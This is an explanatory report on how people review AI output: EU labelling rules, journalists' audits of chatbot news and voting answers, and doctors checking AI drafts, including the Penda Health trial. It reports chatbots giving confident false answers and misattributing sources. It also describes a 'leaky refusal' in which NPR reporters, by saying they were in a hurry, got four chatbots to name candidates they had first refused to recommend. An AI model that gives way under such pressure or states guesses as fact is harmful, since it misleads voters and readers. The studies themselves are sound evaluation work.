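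The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so the next day, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026). Companies can therefore rely on the code to show that they meet Article 50, but the Commission's opinion says that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", as quoted in *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* (2026) on the legal site Mondaq.

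Companies can choose not to sign the code of practice, but they then have to show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign must accept a section in full, so a developer cannot accept the marking rules and leave out corrective action.

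Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, gave them the extra time. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, identifies this law as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July in its *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Many widely used generators were on the market before August, so their developers have had to follow the EU's marking and detection rules only since December.

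By 2 February 2027, signatories will make their watermark detection work together in some way. One option that could help people report problems is a "signpost", a mark that any software can read and that shows which company's tool to use. The resident who saw the false flood picture had no way to find the company behind it, and a signpost could have identified it.

### One million files and nine examples

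The EU code is stricter than the Californian act about submitted files. When a tool requires an upload, signatories will use the file only to look for marks and delete it as soon as the check ends, which the drafters call "zero retention". They may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time for security. The code's exception for "opt-in user feedback" appears with the limits on collecting and using data, but not in the deletion rule, under which signatories also will not keep a verbatim copy. The easiest way to reconcile the two is for the company to delete the copy it checked and let willing users send the file again with a report.

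Few users are likely to report a false alarm and share the file. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people check 1,000,000 files in a month, of which 100,000 are synthetic. The tool finds 90% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Users report 2% of the false alarms, and 5% of those who report also share the file.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Right alarms (90% of 100,000) | 90,000 |
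| Wrong alarms (1% of 900,000) | 9,000 |
| Wrong alarms that users report (2% of 9,000) | 180 |
| Files that the company receives (5% of 180) | 9 |

Of the 99,000 alarms, 9,000 are false, or about 9%. The company could still describe its tool as 98.1% accurate, because the 9,000 false alarms and the 10,000 synthetic files it missed add up to 19,000 errors in a million checks, or 1.9%. According to the code's glossary, companies can break an error rate down, for instance into false positives, but nothing obliges them to publish it that way. The share of false alarms also depends on what people submit. If only 10,000 of the million files were synthetic, the same tool would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so more than half would be false.

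Nine files will probably reveal a common fault but miss a rarer one. Suppose the tool mistakes scans of old film for generated images, and this causes a third of wrong alarms. Nine wrongly flagged files picked at random would include at least one such scan 97% of the time. If the fault caused only 5% of wrong alarms, which would still affect 450 people a month, there would be a 63% chance that none of the nine showed it.

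The nine are not a random sample either. People will share a picture of a beach more readily than a medical scan or an intimate photograph, so the company learns less about the files where a wrong result could do the most damage. It hears even less about the 10,000 synthetic files that the tool missed, because someone who gets no match on a convincing fake has little reason to complain unless they know from another source that it is fake.

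The privacy rules explain only a small part of this shortage. If the company had kept all million files, it would still not know which 9,000 of its 99,000 alarms were wrong. The people who took the pictures know, but reviewers could not reliably tell by looking, given the studies in which people judged images no better than chance. Deletion deprives the company of at most 171 useful files, which belong to people who reported an error without sharing the picture. The company has no feedback on the other 8,820 because nobody reported those errors.

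A clear report button beside the result may therefore do more good than a looser retention rule. If users reported 10% of wrong alarms instead of 2%, the company would hear of 900 and receive 45 files under the same retention rule. The number of reports is a poor measure of the tool, though, because a bigger button could double the reports even if the tool had not changed.

The invented 1% false-positive rate is also high for a tool that only looks for its developer's own marks. At 0.01%, the tool would raise 90 wrong alarms in the same month. Users would report about two of them, and the company would receive roughly one file for every eleven million checks. As the tool improves, the company can therefore rely less on users for examples of its errors.

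### Learning from an error without keeping the picture

Several measures in the EU code make it easier to report an error without giving up a private file. Signatories will let users download a signed result that includes the time, an identifier of the tool and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody can rebuild a photograph from it. A photographer can keep this receipt after the company has deleted her picture. If she later shows the picture to the company, an editor or a regulator, they can compute the hash again and confirm that this is the file the tool flagged. This makes her report much easier to substantiate, which matters because Measure 4.2 covers only substantiated problems. Californian law has no equivalent.

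Signatories will make sure that detection still works after small local changes, such as when a user blurs faces for privacy before uploading. If the tool flags the blurred copy too, the user can send that copy as evidence. Signatories are also encouraged to design tools that need only data derived from the file, which would not reveal what the picture shows. Software that runs on the user's computer protects privacy even more, since the file never leaves it. But then the developer sees neither the file nor the result, and learns of a mistake only if the user reports it.

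A company can also use reports to decide what to test. Suppose that 40 of the 180 people who reported a false alarm mention that they had uploaded a scan of old film. The company could license 10,000 such scans from an archive and run them through the tool. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of them, the engineers would have 500 examples to study, none of them from a user's upload. After a repair, they could run the same scans again to see whether the rate had fallen. This test requires only a sentence from each user, so it would fit both the Californian limits and the EU's deletion rule.

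Neither the Californian section nor Section 1 of the code requires a company to publish what users reported or what it changed as a result. EU authorities can ask a signatory for its compliance documents, but confidentiality rules protect the trade secrets in them. A photographer can find out whether her report improved the tool only if the company tells her or she uploads the same picture again.

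## Journalists as reviewers of AI-written text and answers

Detection tools are weaker for written text than for pictures, and EU lawmakers gave publishers of AI-written text another way to earn readers' trust. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, a deployer who publishes AI-written text to inform people on a matter of public interest must label it, unless a person, such as an editor, has reviewed it and someone takes responsibility for publishing it. Journalists also review AI text they did not publish, by testing what chatbots tell people about the news.

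### When a review replaces the label

The European Commission (2026) explained the scope of the duty in guidelines of 20 July 2026. Text counts as published when a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Matters of public interest include topics such as politics, health, the courts and consumer safety. The duty covers a weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media and an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council, but not a fantasy novel.

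A deployer can publish such text without a label only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text based on its substance. Readers should also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

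Suppose the local news site with the flood picture asks a chatbot to summarise a council decision. The site can publish the summary without a label if the editor compares it with the minutes and corrects it, but not if the editor only fixes the commas. Under the Commission's reading, spell-checking, automated review, quick approval without real engagement, and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't qualify for the exemption. Editing by a second AI system doesn't qualify either. Any substantive AI change after sign-off voids the exemption, for example if the editor checks the summary properly and then asks the chatbot to rewrite it for a younger audience.

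A deployer that breaks this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority.

### A policy, but no record of each review

The European Commission's code of practice requires limited documentation of these conditions. In Commitment 4 of its second section, signatories promise to have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. They must identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they assign to reviews, but the code explicitly exempts them from documenting individual reviews. News organisations already subject to media law or press self-regulation can apply their existing procedures.

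A website can rubber-stamp AI-written text by putting an editor's name on its contact page, adopting a two-page policy and having the editor click "approve" on whatever a chatbot writes. The guidelines rule this out, but a reader could not tell it from real review because the text would appear without a label either way. An inspector would find no record of what the editor had done.

But a register of every review would list who read which draft, when, and perhaps what they changed. In an investigative newsroom, this would reveal a lot about unpublished work to the public authority that asked to see it. The drafters recognised this risk and added that nothing in the commitment affects media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources. A register would also burden small publishers most. A local paper with two staff might find it cheaper to label all its AI text and stop checking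 it, which would be worse for readers than checking it without keeping a record.

A register would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because an editor who clicks "approve" 120 times a day without checking anything still leaves 120 complete records. Staffing is better evidence. If a site publishes 120 AI-written articles a day and has one reviewer on an eight-hour shift, each article gets four minutes, which is too little time to check the facts of a council budget. The overview of staff in Commitment 4 would let an authority do this calculation for signatories outside the media. News organisations that rely on their existing procedures do not have to write one, so an inspector would do better to pick twenty of their published articles and check the facts, which requires no register. On balance, the drafters were probably right to leave the register out, provided that authorities do check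 articles.

The exemption has a drawback that neither side of this argument addresses. As with the flood picture, a newsroom can correct an error without telling the developer, because Commitment 4 has no step for reporting it. Editors who correct AI drafts are doing the kind of expert review that developers pay for elsewhere, but most of their corrections may never reach anyone who could change the model.

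The duty in Article 50(4) also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, although many people now get AI-written news this way and no editor sees it first. The Commission gives this example and explains that the summary is not published because only the user who asked for it can read it.

### Apple's summaries of BBC headlines

In December 2024, an iPhone feature that condenses several notifications from one app into a line or two displayed a false summary under the BBC's name. According to the summary, a man arrested over the killing of an American health-insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, and it had not happened. Apple had introduced the feature to iPhones before the incident.

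The BBC was well placed to notice the false summary because it knew what it had published. It could not correct the summary, which Apple's software had written on the reader's phone, so it complained to Apple. In early January 2025, after another false summary had announced the winner of the world darts championship before the final, Apple promised an update to make it clearer when a text was a summary. The update would have shown readers that Apple's software wrote the text, but it would not have made the summaries more accurate. Later that month, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps.

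Apple's notification summaries for news apps returned later in 2025 with iOS 26. Users choose whether to turn them on, and Apple warns that summarising may change the meaning of a headline. The warning is accurate, but it leaves the checking to readers, who turned on summaries to avoid reading the full notifications.

The suspension came about five weeks after the first false headline. Like Instagram's photographers, the BBC had its own audience, and Apple could quickly switch the feature off. The BBC also had a strong reason to persist, because a developer's mistake can damage a newsroom that had no part in it. In research the BBC published in 2025, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

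### Journalists mark 2,709 answers

Reviewing many AI answers can show how common errors are, which a single false headline can't. In February 2025 the BBC published a test of four AI assistants, in which its journalists found significant problems in just over half of the answers. It then repeated the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

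The organisers chose 30 core questions based on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not pick them to make the assistants fail. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked each question in a fresh chat, with a request that the assistant use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test.

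The organisers then removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists marked the answers, about eleven each once the optional local questions are included. They judged five things:

- whether the facts and direct quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added a slant that the cited source did not have
- whether it gave enough context for a reader who is not an expert

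Journalists could answer "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know" for each of these. A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

Of 2,709 answers to the core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had some issue. Sourcing was the most common cause. The assistants differed a great deal, and how they differed depended on the criterion. The shares below for sourcing, facts and context come from the raw counts in the study's appendix, and the facts column excludes misquotation.

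| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the highest share of answers with significant problems but the fewest significant factual errors. Its problems came from citing sources that did not support its claims, or citing none. Without Gemini, the overall share would have been about 34%. The headline figure of 45% therefore overstates how often assistants got the facts wrong, which was closer to one answer in six.

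Some of the errors show why the reviewers had to be journalists from that newsroom. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a Radio France comedy segment as reporting. A reader checking the link would have had trouble finding the source, because it led to a video from a British newspaper, but a colleague of the comedian recognised the joke at once. In another answer, ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed, when they had done so while his appeal was under way. The BBC's reviewer thought this error was unfair enough to the police to prompt an editorial complaint.

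Other findings depend more on the reviewer's taste. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had said a French politician lacked "experience" where the source suggested he lacked "preparation". Another reviewer might have let that pass. The organisers briefed reviewers with worked examples, and project teams rechecked every issue marked as significant. However, the published method includes no measure of inter-rater agreement and no similar check of answers that reviewers had passed as clean. Any errors they missed would make the true share of faulty answers higher than reported. The reviewers also worked for organisations that were asking for more control over how AI companies use their journalism. That interest could have made them more inclined to find fault, even with the assistants' names removed.

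### Did the assistants improve?

In the BBC's own results, the share of assistants' answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in mid-2025, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. The later round used free versions of the products, while the earlier one used paid versions of three of them, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the organisers had to finalise the later questions further in advance, so fewer of them were about stories that were still developing, the kind that assistants handle worst. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size.

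The assistants also refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the first round. Reviewers repeatedly complained that assistants gave confident explanations where a journalist would write that nobody knows yet. OpenAI researchers, whom the EBU and BBC quote, have suggested that this happens because training and testing reward models for guessing but not for admitting doubt. Journalists can document the false confidence, but only developers can change how they score their models.

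To help developers use their findings, the two organisations published a toolkit alongside the study, with a checklist of what a good answer looks like and a classification of the errors to fix. They asked AI companies to publish their own results regularly by language and country, and to enter a formal dialogue. They also wrote that developers had "not prioritized this issue". The EBU (2025) was looking for a way to continue the tests on a rolling basis. This made sense because OpenAI had already replaced the model behind free ChatGPT by the time the study appeared in October, so a developer could fairly reply that some of the results described a product it no longer offered.

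New tests in 2026 have been smaller or differently designed. Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research body, repeated the study and presented similar results in January (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a series of reports on chatbots' reliability with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, August 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. If that pattern holds, automated fact-checking will catch a shrinking share of the problems in chatbots' answers, and reviewers who know the story will matter more.

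The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for "concrete, and enforceable accountability" from AI companies. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) also reports a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year before. In Britain the share is about one in five, according to a survey by the media regulator Ofcom reported in Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026). The 45% figure is not a measure of today's assistants, since their models have changed a lot since then. But few outside reviewers have the staff to produce a newer figure on the same scale.

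### Chatbots' answers about voting

A wrong answer about a registration deadline can not only misinform a reader but also keep them from voting. In the autumn of 2026, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' real questions about the midterm elections to seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. Although the researchers were not journalists, a journalist publicized their findings and obtained answers from the companies.

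According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote in October were wrong or out of date. The researchers thought 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or out of date on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Across all types of question, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of these errors. When asked about Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for online and postal registration that were later than the real ones.

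Anthropic, which develops Claude, objected that researchers had run part of the test through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions straight to a model. A company's own website or app may add instructions about elections or a prompt to look up current information, and Anthropic's spokesman said that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active in the test. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them comparable. NPR gives no figures showing how close the answers were.

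The dispute over Claude's score is also about how to test chatbots. Questions sent through an API are easy to repeat by the thousand, while typing them into a website takes people and time. The EBU and BBC took the slower route and tested what the public actually sees. IFPG used the API, which makes it easier to run the test every month but lets a developer object that the results don't reflect the public website. That objection has limits, because other businesses build their own chatbots on the same API, and if the safeguards are missing there, the wrong deadlines can reach their customers.

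The same question came up before the previous presidential election. In AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024), election officials and AI researchers rated five models, reached through their APIs, and found more than half of the answers inaccurate. Anthropic said it would add a feature to supply accurate voting information, because it did not retrain its model often enough to keep up with particular elections. Such a feature works outside the model, so it may well protect people on Claude's website but have no effect on a test through the API, which would make both sides of the 2026 argument partly right. Publishing the website comparison would settle the question.

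NPR's own reporters also tried something closer to red teaming. They posed as three New York voters, a liberal, an independent and a conservative, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, Gemini still declined, but Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI supplied names that matched the voter's politics. IFPG's researchers call this a "leaky refusal". An automated test with only one prompt per question would have recorded five refusals.

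Microsoft did not dispute the findings about Copilot. Its spokeswoman told NPR that the company had improved how Copilot answers questions about elections and was still testing and refining it. She did not say what Microsoft had changed or how many errors remained. Her statement became public on 2 November, the day before the election, too late to help anyone who had already failed to register because of a wrong deadline.

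Such a statement can be checked by asking the same questions again. Another nonprofit did so with Google's AI and ChatGPT in several swing states, as CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported. In 2025 it found verifiable factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In follow-up tests in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania in 2026, it found none. This is hard to reconcile with IFPG's figure of one in ten for ChatGPT, unless the two studies asked different questions or differed on whether an outdated answer counts as an error. IFPG describes its study as ongoing, so it could put October's questions to Copilot again and see whether the rate has fallen from one in four.

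## Doctors who check AI drafts and advice

The journalists who marked chatbots' answers probably missed some errors, and nobody can tell how many. Medical researchers can count such misses by deliberately putting errors into AI-written text and asking doctors to review it.

### A draft reply in the inbox

Many health systems let patients write to their doctors through a website or app called a patient portal. Some hospitals have connected the record system behind the portal to a language model, which drafts replies to patients' messages. The doctor should read the question, then either check the draft against the medical record, correct it and send it, or ignore it and write a new reply. The doctor is responsible for the reply in both cases.

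*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives the example of a patient who wrote about a knee and an elbow. The 103-word AI draft raised the possibility of an X-ray and explained where to find test results once they were ready. The doctor sent a 59-word reply instead. As published, the draft already ended with a notice that a named person had reviewed and edited it. If the software adds that notice to every draft, patients who see it learn little about how carefully anyone checked the message.

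Doctors leave most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of their drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Better prompts raised the share from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% never got an answer, so staff had extra text to look at for no benefit. The drafts also do not reliably save time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies by Tai-Seale and colleagues, which found that doctors with drafts spent longer reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages. A Dartmouth team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that drafts often missed the clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's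 *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

Doctors also review AI drafts by discarding bad ones. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), researchers used software to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that doctors had used and 0.69 among the 1,438 that they had not, so doctors seem to reject many of the worst ones. A few subtle omissions, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. But the difference for that error was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 messages.

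### How many planted errors doctors catch

In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked doctors to review them. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

Doctors also struggle to catch errors in a chatbot's diagnostic advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial in Pakistan to measure this. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports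 that they scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the flawed ones lowered scores on the other three cases by about 28 points.

Experience protects doctors only partly. The clearest experimental estimate, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

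| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Once the researchers in these experiments began planting errors, they made 30% to 50% of the suggestions wrong, which is a higher rate than a good tool would have. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a wrong suggestion, but not how many patients wrong suggestions would harm.

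There is also evidence that review works. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes written by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are probably easier to spot than a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph, because they often produce odd sentences. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors weren't copying its assessments, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

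### Automation bias and what makes it worse

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is more than laziness, because people who follow the machine also disregard evidence that contradicts it. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own. This habit is hard to train away because it is useful when the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice led to worse decisions than no advice.

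That review also found that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that everyone defers more when an answer is hard to check. The description of the Pakistani trial on the registry site MedPath also lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives to work quickly as possible causes. These are plausible, but the trial did not vary any of them. Fluent text may also contribute, since people may read a confident style as a sign of accuracy, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether this makes automation bias worse in medicine.

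A doctor who has read fifty good drafts in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. If better models make errors rarer, doctors may therefore catch a smaller share of them. Short experiments can't reproduce this problem.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing also makes people worse reviewers over time, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They mainly discuss AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. An agent produces more text than its user can read and keeps asking for permission, so the user starts approving without looking. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and loses the skill needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in 1983, when she wrote that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

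Their last step is that developers often train models on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward smooth text over correct text. In the inbox, this could happen if a company counted every draft sent unchanged as a good one. Errors that doctors missed would then enter the company's data as successes.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence for its claims varies in strength. Many experiments show automation bias and anchoring. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is thinner, and includes programmers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The training loop is a hypothesis, which they call a potential loop. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that search engines return results to evaluate while agents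 take actions. This reply is weaker for a doctor's inbox, where the AI only drafts a message and the doctor must send it.

### Warning lights, highlights and questions

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested whether a warning could restore doctors' attention. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model than the one in the Pakistani trial. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, supplied by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without these warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

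The warning worked, but the planted errors may have been unusually easy for the three other models to detect. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and the doctor would then see a green light despite the error.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that highlights possible errors in AI summaries of medical texts. It puts red flags on summary sentences that the source probably does not support, and blue flags on important source sentences that the summary probably left out. In 75 reviews, the share of omissions found rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. Most of the gain seems to have come from the flags themselves, since the clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, a change that was not statistically significant. The three clinicians were also co-authors of the paper. Highlighting saves doctors little reading on long documents,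 because the software flagged 66% of the sentences in the long records behind hospital discharge summaries, compared with 29% in conversations between doctors and patients.

Omissions matter a great deal in the notes of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the record for a clinician to sign. *One note in three* (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Many companies use a second language model to check such notes, and Fox and colleagues tested this method by deleting facts from accurate notes. The checking models scored the incomplete note below the original only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For notes with added or altered facts, they did so 79% to 94% of the time.

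Models that checked notes for omissions did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even the version that caught the most incomplete notes found only 36.9% of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, doctors were no worse at catching omissions than other errors, but they missed most of both. A list of facts might also help doctors by giving them something definite to look for.

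Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them record their own judgement first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this as a defence against anchoring, though they concede that users may dislike tools that prevent over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different prompts for reflection that interrupted users of an AI writing tool. People overlooked errors most often after a "what if" prompt and least often after a prompt about assumptions. The difference between these two prompts was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from having no prompt.

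Evidence on whether explanations help is also mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment with radiology cases in which doctors corrected more of the model's errors when it explained its reasoning.

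Mitchell and colleagues also propose turning the planted-error experiment into a routine check. An employer would hide known errors, or "canaries", in the AI output that staff review, and give people who miss them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance. A hospital would also have to stop each missed canary before it reached a patient.

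### AI Consult and its three colours

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, software comments on decisions that clinicians have already made. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year under supervision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda and its record-system supplier built the tool, AI Consult, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

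In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and returns one of three alert levels.

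| Alert | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

Even after a red alert, the clinician can leave the decision as it is.

Penda spent months adjusting when alerts appear and how serious a problem must be to trigger one. At first the software ran when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. In early tests, too many red alerts were about incomplete patient histories. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed that threshold. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. The staff made these changes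 mainly by rewriting the model's instructions and examples.

Penda then gave the tool to half of its clinicians and kept adjusting it. In surveys and online discussions, these clinicians told the quality team about alerts that called for medical tests the clinics did not have. Staff who sat in on consultations noticed that the advice came too late to be useful when many clinicians used the tool at once, a problem that earlier testing had not shown. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

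Penda judged its progress by the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved. In the first month this was 35% to 40%, about the same as in a comparison group of clinicians for whom the software ran without showing its alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound, so it worked with staff on responding to them. Respected colleagues in each clinic offered weekly coaching, and clinicians learned how their own rate compared with their peers'. The share fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

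### Fewer errors, but no clear change in patients' health

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Within each clinic, Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians got the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, rated the written records of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The figures imply that the panel still found treatment errors in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

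In the first month the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the improvement, which is plausible, but Penda was also changing the tool's thresholds and speed, so the study cannot isolate the coaching's effect.

The clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for clinicians without the tool. This is some evidence against the idea that working with AI erodes skill, although eleven weeks is a short time and the clinicians may partly have learned how to write notes that avoid red alerts.

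There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI funded the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. When two raters assessed the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error (Fleiss' kappa was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The raters saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. They found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final treatment alert was green, against 68% where it was red, so a clinician who takes green as approval may check less carefully than they should.

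In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost immediately afterwards, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial designed mainly to measure the effect on patients' health, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Nature Medicine published the results on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

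Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and serious mistakes such as a missed diagnosis. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to rule out a modest fall.

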